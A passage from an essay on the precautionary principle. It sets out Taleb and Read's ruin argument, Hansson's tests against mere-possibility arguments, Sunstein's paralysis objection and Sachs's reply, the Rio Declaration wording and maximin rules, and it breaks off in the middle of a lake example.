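Jonas expected people to laugh at warnings that did not come true. The Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes his reply that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and that it would therefore be unjust to mock the alarmists if things turned out less badly. This is a fair defence of a warning that people acted on, but it is less useful for telling good warnings from bad ones, because a false alarm and a successful warning can look the same afterwards.

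The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm object to giving evidence of harm extra weight. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that anyone who systematically discounts evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs, which could eventually do more harm than good. One reply, from the philosopher Stephen John, is that scientists want to know what is true, while regulators mainly want to prevent harm, so a regulator can reasonably act on evidence that would not satisfy a scientist. Someone can accept this reply without distorting any beliefs, just as a householder can buy fire insurance while believing that a fire is very unlikely.

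A harder question is how plausible the catastrophe has to be. Bertrand Guillaume notes that for Jonas a worst case can be decisive even if it is merely possible, whereas supporters of most precautionary principles expect to revise their measures as knowledge improves. People can imagine worst cases for almost anything, so a rule this broad needs a way to choose among them.

### The ruin argument

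In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Nassim Taleb, who writes about probability and extreme events, and the philosopher Rupert Read argue with their colleagues that the precautionary principle should be used only against ruin. By ruin they mean a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing his whole fortune or a species going extinct. The ruin must also be able to spread through a whole system, as with the extinction of humanity. For harm that stays local, they recommend ordinary risk management, in which people compare costs and benefits.

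Their main argument concerns repetition. Suppose that an action has a probability *p* of causing ruin each time somebody takes it. The chance of surviving it once is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per trial, this gives:

| Number of trials | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% |
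| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% |

If the chance of ruin in each trial, *p*, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 trials is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of ruin is about 63 per cent. With a smaller *p*, ruin takes more trials to become likely, but its chance still approaches 100 per cent as the trials continue, as long as *p* stays above zero and does not shrink.

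Taleb and colleagues argue that a risk of 1 in 10,000 seems reasonable when somebody takes it once, but the same reasoning makes the next one seem reasonable too, and the one after that. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". Because proof of ruin would come too late to be useful, they say that whoever proposes an action with such a risk must show with "near-certainty" that it is safe. This standard is much higher than the FDA's, but they would apply it to far fewer things.

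Supporters of this view also make an argument that does not depend on taking a risk repeatedly. If people measure harm by its duration as well as its severity, permanent destruction is an infinite harm. Multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This argument is less convincing than the one based on repeated risks, because it treats a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin as exactly as bad as a one-in-two chance. It also gives no guidance if doing nothing carries some chance of ruin too.

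#### Why crossing the road is different

Taleb and colleagues argue that crossing a road differs from risking human extinction because one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's, and may even make others more careful. A society can survive a steady number of road deaths, whereas extinction would end humanity, which, unlike a person, has no fixed limit on its life. This is the main reply to critics who might say that the precautionary argument would require people to stay at home, since they risk death whenever they cross a road. Pedestrians also reduce their risk by looking before they cross.

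The arithmetic does apply to the individual pedestrian, and the result depends heavily on the size of *p*. Someone who crosses ten roads a day makes 10,000 crossings in less than three years. If each carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, most people would be dead by then. The real risk must be far smaller, since most people die of something else before a crossing kills them.

#### Whether the probability is real

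The calculation depends on the trials continuing at the same risk. If people learn enough from each trial to halve the risk of the next, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total chance of ruin stays below 1 in 5,000 however many trials there are. An action that nobody repeats carries only its own risk. So the argument is best understood as a warning against repeatedly accepting such gambles, and it is a weaker reason to refuse any particular one.

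The calculation also needs *p* to be above zero, because a risk of zero is still zero after 10,000 trials. For an untested technology, usually all anyone knows is that nobody has shown *p* to be zero. Concluding from this that *p* is positive would be an argument from ignorance.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that a technology is harmless and an even chance that each use carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin. The chance of surviving 10,000 uses is then about 68 per cent, rather than the 37 per cent it would be if the danger were certain. With more uses, it falls towards 50 per cent but never below, because there is an even chance that the technology is harmless. The probability of eventual ruin can be no higher than the probability that the danger is real. An even chance of ruin would be an excellent reason to stop, but if the regulator thought the danger had only one chance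 in a million of being real, treating ruin "as if it were inevitable" would wildly exaggerate the risk.

Taleb and colleagues write of "genuine" risk, and they say their principle would not require precautions against the Loch Ness monster, which could at worst harm people at Loch Ness. They think analysts can often tell from a system's structure whether damage could spread through it, even when they cannot calculate a probability. Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, similarly requires a real possibility of very large harm, not just a logical one. This condition is sensible, but it requires evidence, so a critic must show that a technology could plausibly cause ruin before its proponent has to show near-certain safety.

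#### The dispute over genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues think that genetically modified crops clearly meet the condition, and that small-scale nuclear power does not. A reactor accident can be terrible, but its effects are local and engineers have studied them extensively. Modified plants can spread on their own and cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate them. According to the paper, modified varieties made up almost 90 per cent of the corn and 94 per cent of the soybeans in the United States by 2014, so a mistake could affect nearly everyone.

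Defenders of genetically modified crops often reply that farmers have altered plants by breeding for thousands of years. According to the paper, traditional breeding was slow and local, so a harmful variety would usually die out before it spread. Genetic engineers can move a gene from a fish into a tomato, and seed companies can then spread the result across a continent within a few years.

A modified crop could spread widely without being able to cause ruin. Maize barely survives without farmers to sow it, and they could stop sowing a variety that turned out to be harmful. If a modified food slowly made people ill, the damage might be enormous, as it was with lead, but people could stop eating it. By the paper's own distinction, that would be a matter for risk management. The paper also attributes a large part of the danger to monoculture, the planting of one crop over huge areas, which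 farmers can do with ordinary seed.

The same disagreement affects the argument about hunger. Supporters of modified crops point to "golden rice", which contains a precursor of vitamin A and might help people whose diet lacks it. Taleb and colleagues prefer older remedies, such as adding vitamins to food. They compare using famine to argue for modified crops with urging the poor to play Russian roulette for money. This comparison assumes that the crops pose a serious danger, which their supporters dispute.

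The argument has reached at least one court. In December 2015, the Supreme Court of the Philippines relied on the precautionary principle when it ruled against field trials of a modified aubergine. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, an essay on Read's website, welcomes the decision as a landmark and reports that scientists in the Philippines and America attacked it as "anti-science". The court reversed itself in July 2016 because the trials were over and the case was moot, so it did not settle whether the crop was dangerous.

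## The objection that almost nothing has been proven safe

The paralysis objection is that a demand for proof of safety, applied evenly, would forbid every course of action. If a company must show that its sweetener is safe before selling it, a critic can ask why the same rule doesn't apply to this year's sofa fabrics or a new school timetable, which nobody has tested in a long trial. In casual argument, people usually just say that almost nothing has been proven safe, so it makes no sense to single out one technology.

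This objection covers at least three different arguments. The first is that people can imagine a disaster following from anything they do, so the list of worries never ends. The second is that anyone who imagines a disaster that a precaution would prevent can also imagine one that it would cause. The third and most serious is that precautions carry real risks, not just imagined ones, so a rule against unproven risks would forbid the precautions too. An answer to one of these arguments may not answer the others.

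### An endless supply of possible disasters

The argument from endless supply has three premises:

1. For any action, somebody can describe a way in which it might end in disaster, and nobody can prove that it won't.
2. Anyone who worries about one action for this reason must, to be consistent, worry about all the others.
3. Nobody can worry about everything.

The conclusion is that a lack of proof of safety gives people no reason to worry about anything.

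In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts something close to the first premise. He uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws a conclusion from the bare fact that an action can lead to an outcome. His subject was nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Critics feared brain implants for mind control and self-replicating machines that might replace the human race. Enthusiasts hoped for cheap solar energy, cures for cancer and even the revival of people frozen after death. Nobody knew whether anyone could ever build these devices. Hansson noticed that each camp recognized the uncertainty of the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty of its own.

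He points out that people can make such arguments without limit, because almost any action or decision not to act might set off a social conflict that eventually leads to a war.

The second premise is much weaker, and a short dialogue by Hansson shows why. One speaker advises a friend to stop smoking because cigarettes can kill him. The smoker replies that thousands of things can kill him, that the newspapers have recently warned about eggs, meat and milk, and that he can't give up all of them. The first speaker answers that the dangers from food are quite uncertain, whereas scientists have shown that about half of smokers die early from smoking.

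The smoker's reply to his friend's first argument is a good one, because "it can kill you" on its own works just as well against eggs. But his friend then gives a reason that doesn't apply to eggs, and the number of other things that might kill the smoker is no longer relevant. Consistency requires people to treat dangers alike only when the evidence for them is alike, so they can treat a well-studied danger differently from an imaginary one.

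The claim that almost nothing has been proven safe also depends on the double meaning of "proof". It is true if proof means certainty, but sellers have proven many products safe by legal standards. The list of products still unproven by those standards is long but finite, and a regulator can start with the most worrying.

#### How many dangers can be likely at once

Probability also limits how worrying an endless list of dangers can be. If no two of the dangers can both happen, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/*e* of them can have a probability of *e* or higher. For example, no more than 100 can have a probability of 1 per cent or higher, and no more than a million can have a probability of one in a million or higher.

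The possible causes of human extinction are a natural example, since humanity can die out only once. Somebody can go on inventing new ones for ever, but at most 100 can each have a 1 per cent chance of being the one that does it. If the outcomes are equally bad, the items on an endless list cannot all deserve the same worry. (The outcomes might instead get worse as fast as they get less likely, which is the source of a puzzle called Pascal's mugging.)

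This arithmetic doesn't show that any particular danger is negligible. The danger under discussion might be one of the few likely ones, and only evidence about it can show whether it is.

The limit also disappears when several dangers can come true together. Suppose a regulator has 10,000 untested chemicals and thinks each has a 5 per cent chance of causing cancer. If only one could be harmful, at most 20 could have a probability that high. But one chemical being harmful doesn't make the others harmless, so all 10,000 can have a 5 per cent chance, and the regulator should expect about 500 to cause cancer. With a longer list, the regulator should expect more harmful chemicals and be more concerned.

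Some supporters of precaution, including Taleb and colleagues, apply the principle only to catastrophes, as LSE's *Risky Business* also recommends. This excludes most everyday worries, such as crossing a road, but not imaginary catastrophes, which Hansson's example of war shows are as easy to invent as imaginary accidents.

### Hansson's two tests

Hansson accepts some mere possibility arguments. He imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody warns him that it might be loaded. Hansson says the visitor should listen, even though he has no reason to believe that it is loaded.

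Hansson compares this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to the right organ, because they might prove toxic after years of use. He finds this second argument much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments. He proposes two tests to separate the good arguments from the bad.

#### The test of alternative effects

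A critic can use the test of alternative effects against the argument that people should not take an action because it can have a bad effect. The critic looks for a good effect that the same action can have. The argument fails if the good effect is at least as plausible as the bad one and achieving it is at least as urgent as avoiding the bad one. When someone argues for an action because it can have a good effect, the critic looks for a possible bad effect instead.

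One fear is that nanotechnology will lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour. The same technology might produce implants that let disabled people move and feel their bodies again.

Another of Hansson's examples, flying robots the size of insects, is harder to settle. If engineers built them, armies might use them to attack. But states might also use them to gather intelligence, which could make war less likely if rivals who know more about each other are less inclined to fight. The objector can answer that terrorists might use the robots too, and the other side can reply that the robots would make it much harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves this dispute open and values the test for making both sides examine their assumptions.

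#### The test of alternative causes

Under the test of alternative causes, the argument fails if an equally bad outcome is just as plausible without the action as with it.

Some critics of nanotechnology warned of a "nano divide", a growing inequality between people with and without access to it. Hansson replies that any useful new technology might have this effect, including any funded in its place. Large divides already exist in sanitation and medicine. The nano divide may be a good reason to worry about how societies share new technologies, but it doesn't justify stopping nanotechnology in particular.

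A hopeful argument can fail in the same way. Supporters said that nanotechnology might provide a cheap way to take the salt out of seawater. Since nobody knew whether a cheap method would come from nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else, that possibility was at best a reason to fund research in general.

#### What the tests leave undecided

The warning about the pistol passes both tests. Pulling the trigger offers the visitor nothing as urgent as staying alive, and he won't shoot himself if he puts the gun down. But the danger probably isn't a *bare* possibility, because everyone knows that people load pistols and that a loaded one kills. Few questions about technology are as simple as this one, where the only doubt is whether somebody has loaded this pistol and the visitor loses nothing by playing safe.

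The untested sweetener is more typical. A critic says that it can damage the liver. Without any data, someone can reply that it can protect the liver, or that the sugar people would otherwise eat can do as much damage. Both tests then defeat the critic's argument. But if rats that eat the sweetener develop liver damage, protection becomes less plausible than harm, and the first reply fails. Hansson includes the plausibility condition to prevent people from using mere possibilities to set aside real information about what is likely.

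The condition is less helpful when nobody knows anything about either effect. Hansson counts two effects as equally plausible if people cannot tell which is more plausible, so almost any imagined benefit can cancel an imagined harm. This is a reasonable way to dismiss a weak argument, but it does not show that the harm and the benefit are equally likely, only that people do not know which is more likely.

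The tests also depend on a judgement of how urgent each effect is, which they cannot provide. People who agree on all the facts about brain implants may still disagree about whether restoring movement to some patients matters as much as protecting everyone from mind control. Hansson says in a footnote that if the two effects are equally urgent, the argument against the action fails, but this does not show that the action should go ahead.

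An argument that survives both tests only warrants a closer look, for which Hansson suggests criteria such as whether the technology is new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it interferes with a complex system in balance. He does not say how much precaution a surviving argument would justify.

### The opposite catastrophe

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson criticised what he called the catastrophe principle. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain it as a version of the precautionary principle that requires people to act against a catastrophe if, for all anyone knows, it could happen, even without evidence that it is likely.

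Manson compared this with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people who doubt whether God exists should try to believe anyway, because they would lose little if they were wrong and gain an infinite reward if they were right. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, put this in modern terms: any chance that God exists, however small, gives believing an infinite expected value, while not believing has a finite one. The argument that permanent destruction is an infinite harm has the same form.

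A well-known reply is the many-gods objection. For all anyone knows, a god exists who rewards people for following the evidence and severely punishes those who believe just to be on the safe side. Belief might then lead to an infinite loss, so the wager no longer gives a reason to believe.

Manson thinks the catastrophe principle fails in the same way, because any precaution might also lead to catastrophe. In his example, which Rendall (2017) reports in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, cutting greenhouse gas emissions might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring to power militarist governments that might start a nuclear war. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough, the principle both requires and forbids cutting emissions. A defender could add that a precaution must not itself carry any possibility of catastrophe, but then no precaution would qualify.

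This defeats any principle under which bare possibility is enough. Later writers have replied mainly by bringing probability back in.

#### Why probability still counts

Infinite stakes seem to make probability irrelevant, since half of infinity is still infinity. Hájek and Jackson show that this reasoning has strange results. Even someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe in God has an infinite expected value, and so does someone who will believe only if one particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery.

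Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, conclude that the many-gods objection is a problem with the formal version of the wager, not its substance. They think that anyone choosing between a 90 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of an infinite reward should obviously take the 90 per cent, even though both have infinite expected value. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, also disputes the more ambitious form of the objection. If they are right, two options are not equally bad just because both could end in disaster, and people should still prefer the one that is less likely to.

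Rendall has a simpler reply for worldly catastrophes. Devastating the planet would be an enormous but finite loss, so it can be weighed by its probability in the ordinary way. Suppose continued emissions have a 1 in 100 chance of permanently impoverishing humanity, and cutting them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. If the outcomes are equally bad, the danger from continued emissions counts a thousand times as much. These figures are invented, but Rendall argues that the real comparison is also lopsided, because scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have good evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones.

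The economist William Nordhaus warned that people who gave infinite weight to every tiny chance of ruin would "drown in a sea of anxiety". Rendall answers that very few threats, nuclear war among them, have a cause as well understood as that of global warming. For most actions, people have no more reason to expect catastrophe from acting than from refraining.

That leaves cases in which people have only a faint hunch. Rendall considers the idea that television broadcasts could attract aliens, who might destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal. If somebody feels that hostile aliens are very slightly more likely than helpful ones, should television stations shut down? Rendall does not dismiss the question out of hand. He points out that the physicist Arthur Compton was right to consider whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere,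 even if the chance was only about three in a million.

The comparison is loose because physicists could use their knowledge of nuclear reactions to study the danger from the bomb, whereas nobody knows anything about alien intentions. A hunch about aliens might reverse overnight without new information, and a policy based on it would have to reverse too.

#### How much evidence to ask for

Turner and Hartzell think that a seemingly natural response, requiring some evidence of a catastrophe before taking precautions, creates a new difficulty. If a principle applies only when there is strong evidence of harm, it will not apply under scientific uncertainty, which is when people wanted to use it. If weak evidence is enough, people may understand so little about the causes of the harm that they cannot tell which precautions would work.

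This is a real trade-off, though it doesn't rule out a compromise. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem quotes a later wording of the principle that applies if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" for a catastrophe. Global warming clearly meets that condition, and hostile aliens do not. Manson's story about nuclear war is harder to classify. It isn't absurd, since a depression did help militarists to power in the 1930s, but it is much less likely than the harm that emissions cuts would prevent. Requiring plausibility rules out some dangers on both sides, but others may remain on each.

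### The risks of precaution itself

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein begins with the simpler objection that guarding against every remote risk would cost so much that everyone would end up poor. He finds this convincing but incomplete, because poverty is a danger too, and a precautionary principle would seem to call for precautions against it. His own objection to the strong version of the principle is that "it leads in no direction at all".

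The strong version, as he defines it, requires the government to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. To avoid absurdity, he grants that the risk must have minimal scientific plausibility. He then argues that regulation and inaction both create risks that meet this condition. If so, the strong principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

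Because of the condition about plausibility, Sunstein's argument is harder to answer than Manson's. He relies on risks of the kind that regulators meet in practice:

- **Medicines.** Long testing protects patients from harmful drugs, but some patients die while they wait for good ones.
- **Nuclear power.** A country that bans it avoids the danger of accidents but may burn more coal, which has its own health risks and contributes to global warming.
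- **Ground-level ozone.** This pollutant appears to cause illness and death, but there is also evidence that it reduces skin cancer and cataracts.
- **Asbestos.** The EPA banned most products containing it in 1989, but many of the likely substitutes were also known to cause cancer.
- **Arsenic in drinking water.** Lowering the American limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million a year and might save anywhere from five lives a year to more than 100. If the cost led local water companies to close, people might dig private wells with even more arsenic in them.

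Sunstein argues that many people think the principle tells them what to do because they notice only some of the risks. Someone who notices only the danger of nuclear accidents, for example, will see a ban as the obvious precaution. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they pay more attention to a new drug's side effects than to the patients it might have saved. They think of dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and overlook others, such as heat waves. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, to ignore how unlikely some disasters are, and to forget that a regulation can have effects far from its target.

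This plausibly explains how people choose which option to call cautious, but it doesn't show that they choose wrongly. A person might fear a chemical because of a vivid news story and still be right that it is dangerous. The legal scholar David Dana argues that biases can also favour inaction, because people avoid a sure loss now even when accepting it would prevent a larger but uncertain one later. In his view, a precautionary principle can help correct this.

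Sunstein objects only to the strong version of the precautionary principle. He thinks weaker versions are sensible, such as the Rio Declaration's statement that a lack of certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures, and useful against people who demand unambiguous proof of harm.

### Sachs's defence of strong precaution

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the environmental law professor Noah Sachs replies that Sunstein has misunderstood what strong precaution requires. Sachs defines it as a presumption in favour of regulating anything that poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat. A proponent can overcome the presumption by showing that the risk is acceptable, and legislators decide what "acceptable" means. They might require, for example, that the benefits outweigh the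 risks or that the proponent use the best available safety equipment. Until the proponent meets the standard, the restriction could range from a warning label to a complete ban.

On this account, strong precaution is a rule about who must justify a risk, and it allows many risks once someone has justified them.

Sachs calls Sunstein's definition a "caricature" built on obscure and unusually extreme statements. He has a point, since a law that required regulation of every speculative danger at any cost would have little in common with drug approval or REACH. But the extreme version has had real advocates. Sunstein quotes the president of Friends of the Earth asking for a halt to certain activities until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur", and the Sierra Club wanted proof of "harmlessness". Sunstein's argument succeeds against those demands. Sachs himself rejects a zero-risk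 standard, and he adds a condition to the Wingspread wording that the threat must be serious.

#### Acting despite risks on both sides

Sachs's best example is the licensing of doctors. Without licensing, untrained people might perform surgery, but licensing also reduces the number of doctors, and some patients in places that are short of them may die for lack of care. About 65 million Americans lived in areas with too few health professionals when he wrote. Sunstein's reasoning implies that a cautious legislator should be unable to choose between these risks. Yet all 50 states require people to prove they are qualified before practising medicine, and hardly anyone finds the choice paralysing.

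Legislators can also make exceptions where a restriction would create risks of its own. Critics of precaution often say that a ban on the pesticide DDT would cause more deaths from malaria. The Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, bans DDT worldwide but lets governments register to keep using it against mosquitoes. The FDA similarly has faster procedures for drugs that patients urgently need.

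Some opposing risks are also much more speculative than the dangers they are weighed against. In 2008 Congress banned several phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, from children's toys because they can disrupt the development of the sex organs. Manufacturers might conceivably have switched to something worse. Sachs argues that legislators did not have to give this possibility the same weight as a danger scientists had documented. He would also require companies to supply basic data on possible substitutes so that regulators could compare them.

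Sachs answers the charge of paralysis by accusing the critics of causing "paralysis by analysis". In 2011, American chemical law required the EPA to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" and to choose the least burdensome way of dealing with it. Courts took this to require the agency to compare the costs and benefits of a series of alternatives. The EPA's asbestos ban failed in court under this law in 1991. By the time Sachs wrote, the agency had ordered tests on about 200 of some 84,000 chemicals.

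The asbestos case supports both writers to some extent. Sunstein was right that a ban could push manufacturers towards other dangerous materials, and a regulator who ignored this might have done harm. But the duty to analyse the alternatives so thoroughly left a known carcinogen on sale. Sachs makes a similar point about arsenic. He doubts that anyone could work out how many families would dig private wells or how ill they would become, so an opponent of the new limit could raise this danger without having to show how large it was.

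#### How far the reply succeeds

Sachs answers the charge that strong precaution forbids everything. A presumption sets a definite rule. An unqualified doctor may not operate and a company may not sell an untested drug, but both know what they must do to change this. A presumption also limits how much precaution people must take, which Turner and Hartzell think most versions of the principle fail to do. They observe that somebody can nearly always think of one more safety measure. Under a licensing rule, the applicant can stop after meeting the standard.

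But the presumption avoids paralysis by requiring a company to justify its new drug without requiring the regulator to justify each month of delay. Sunstein can fairly ask why the danger from the drug should count for more than the danger from going without it. Saying "better safe than sorry" does not answer him, because a patient who needs the drug could say the same in favor of approving it.

Sachs has better answers than the slogan. Like other supporters of strong precaution, he argues that it gives companies an incentive to do research and is fairer to the people who bear the risk. These are good reasons to make sellers supply evidence but weaker reasons to make a dying patient wait, and the FDA partly acknowledges this with its faster procedures.

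The exceptions Sachs praises also depend on comparing risks. Negotiators could not have written the exception for malaria without considering what would happen if they banned DDT altogether. This supports Sunstein's demand that people look at the risks on both sides, even though his claim about paralysis is wrong. Sachs accepts much of this. He wants legislators to consider the opposing risks they can identify, but he objects to requiring them to calculate every such risk before acting.

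Another problem arises if no option meets the standard. Suppose a law allowed power stations to run only if their owners showed that the stations caused no serious harm, and neither nuclear nor coal plants could pass. Hospitals would lose their electricity. To prevent this, legislators would have to judge each source against its realistic alternatives, so that at least one could pass. Strong precaution can therefore be workable or paralysing, depending on the standard of proof.

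Sachs would not apply the precautionary principle everywhere. Natural disasters and contagious diseases have no proponent who could bear the burden of proof, and he doubts that arguing about it would help with climate change. Reviewing applications also requires expert staff and can protect established companies from competition. He thinks lawsuits and insurance work well enough for skydiving and chainsaws.

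### Unproven does not mean safe

The paralysis objection shows that a bare possibility of harm cannot justify a precaution, because there is also a bare possibility that the precaution will cause harm. People need a further reason to treat one possibility as more serious than the other, such as evidence, a known mechanism, or a good argument that one mistake would be far worse. Someone who says only that nobody has proved the sweetener safe has not yet given such a reason.

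The objection defeats an argument for worrying about the sweetener, but it does not show that the sweetener is safe, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The smoker had a good answer when the friend had said only that cigarettes can kill, but cigarettes were still just as dangerous. Concluding that a product is safe because the case against it is weak would be another argument from ignorance.

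The objection also doesn't work against someone who can show more than a possibility of harm. In 1922 a defender of leaded petrol could have answered William Mansfield Clark's warning about lead dust by saying that nobody had proved the other ingredients of petrol safe either. Clark could have agreed and still pointed out that lead was a known poison and that there was a likely way for people to breathe it.

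## How precautionary principles are worded to answer the objection

Most official precautionary principles apply only when a threat passes stated tests of seriousness and plausibility, a position known as qualified precaution. Its supporters accept that a mere possibility of harm cannot justify a restriction, but they still want regulators to act before anyone has proved harm. Whether a principle can meet both aims depends on its wording.

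### The three parts of a precautionary principle

Neil Manson, the critic who compared precaution with Pascal's wager, finds three parts in every version of the principle, according to Turner and Hartzell. The damage condition sets how bad the harm must be, and the knowledge condition sets how well supported the link between the activity and the harm must be. If a threat meets both conditions, people must apply the third part, the remedy, which might be a ban, a regulation or just money for research on alternatives.

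Suppose a regulator adopts the rule "If animal studies suggest that an additive causes cancer, its maker must put a warning on the label." The damage is cancer, the required knowledge is suggestive evidence from animal studies, and the remedy is a label. If the regulator replaces "animal studies suggest" with "it is possible", every additive, including salt, needs a warning.

The paralysis objection depends on a knowledge condition so weak that the possible harms of every precaution meet it too. A stricter damage condition doesn't help, since people can imagine catastrophic harm as easily as minor harm. A milder remedy helps a little. If the rule only requires an investigation, it forbids nothing, but the regulator still has an endless list of things to investigate.

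The knowledge condition can be too strict as well as too lenient. Carter and Peterson describe both mistakes in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*. A rule that is too easy to trigger would require action against cycling because of unsubstantiated claims that it does some trivial harm. A rule that required near-certainty of the worst imaginable damage would hardly ever apply.

*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports that writers often sort the wordings into strong, moderate and weak. Under a strong wording, the mere possibility of severe damage requires measures, whatever they cost. Under a moderate one, an uncertain threat is a reason for measures, and under a weak one, uncertainty does not rule them out. The paper classes the Wingspread Statement as strong, although the statement refers to threats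 rather than possibilities. A single scale can mislead, because a wording might require good evidence but impose a total ban, or require very little evidence but impose only a label.

### The Rio Declaration

The best-known qualified wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of "full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

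The principle applies only when the damage would be serious or irreversible and the remedy is worth its cost. It does not require certainty, but its text does not specify how much evidence is needed for a possibility to count as a threat.

Principle 15 avoids paralysis because it rules out only one excuse for inaction, scientific uncertainty. A government can still reject a measure because it costs too much or would do more harm than good. Turner and Hartzell point out the awkward consequence that someone who takes no precautions at all fully complies with the wording, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as the reason.

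Critics call the weak wordings trivial because no reasonable person would insist on complete certainty. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes this as half of a dilemma, since strong wordings are said to contradict themselves. But people with commercial interests, such as the defenders of leaded petrol, have insisted on something close to certainty, and Principle 15 rules out that excuse.

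Even so, the EPA could not have used the principle to work out how much lead to take out of petrol. Steel treats this part of precaution as a rule about which decision rules are acceptable. It excludes any way of making decisions that scientific uncertainty could bring to a halt, but it does not determine whether, say, an arsenic limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion.

### Plausible and serious threats

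The philosopher David Resnik fills in more of what the Rio wording leaves out. In his version, as given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people should take "reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate threats that are plausible and serious". A threat's seriousness depends on how much harm it could do and whether that harm is reversible. Reasonable measures should be effective, cost-effective, proportionate to the threat, realistic about it and consistent from case to case.

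Resnik considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it. These arguments might be based on analogy, precedent, explanatory power, or how well the hypothesis fits with what scientists already know. William Mansfield Clark's warning about leaded petrol would have met this test without any new experiments.

Resnik insists that plausibility is different from even minimal probability. People may accept that a threat is plausible and still think it almost certain not to happen. The principle can therefore be applied when no probabilities are available, but it also covers threats that most people would ignore, such as one whose mechanism is well understood but would need ten unlikely steps in a row to do any damage. Resnik's other terms have to limit the response in such cases, since an expensive measure against a remote threat would not be reasonable.

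UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, uses a similar knowledge condition, that the harm is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". Its damage condition is that the harm must be morally unacceptable. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss one way of defining this, proposed by the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur, which considers whether the harm could fall on people who have not freely agreed to the risk. It may be acceptable to play Russian roulette alone, but not with the gun to somebody else's head, even if the chance of killing them is one in many millions.

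Lack of consent is a good reason to treat leaded petrol differently from skydiving, but it is too broad to be the whole test. A driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and so does a builder who puts up a scaffold. A test that ruled out every such risk, however small, would bring back the paralysis objection.

### Choosing the best worst case

Some writers have tried to base a precautionary principle on maximin, a rule from decision theory for choosing without probabilities. Under maximin, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

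Maximin is too cautious to be a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. It would do so even if there were only a 1 per cent chance of the circumstances that favour that option.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule, using conditions suggested by John Rawls. He would apply maximin only if:

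1. nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure;
2. the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and
4. the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Suppose a company has an untested food dye whose molecule closely resembles a known carcinogen. The dye is slightly brighter than an old one that researchers have tested thoroughly. With invented payoffs, the choice looks like this:

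| | New dye is harmless | New dye causes cancer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the new dye | 12 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Keep the old dye | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Maximin selects the old dye. Gardiner's conditions also hold, because nobody knows how likely the cancers are, a brighter colour is worth only 2, the cancers would be unacceptable, and the resemblance makes them a credible threat.

Now suppose the new substance is a medicine for a fatal disease with no other treatment. Selling it has a payoff of 100 if it is harmless and −1,000 if it causes cancer. Withholding it has a payoff of −500 either way, because the patients die. Maximin implies withholding the drug. Gardiner's version does not apply, because the guaranteed minimum is terrible and the patients care a great deal about doing better. He therefore avoids the objection that precaution ignores the losses it causes.

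Hansson, who defends maximin as the precautionary rule, has an example in which the cautious choice is less obvious. A lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding a chemical, iron acetate, might save it, might be unnecessary or might be useless. Either way, it would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the payoffs are:

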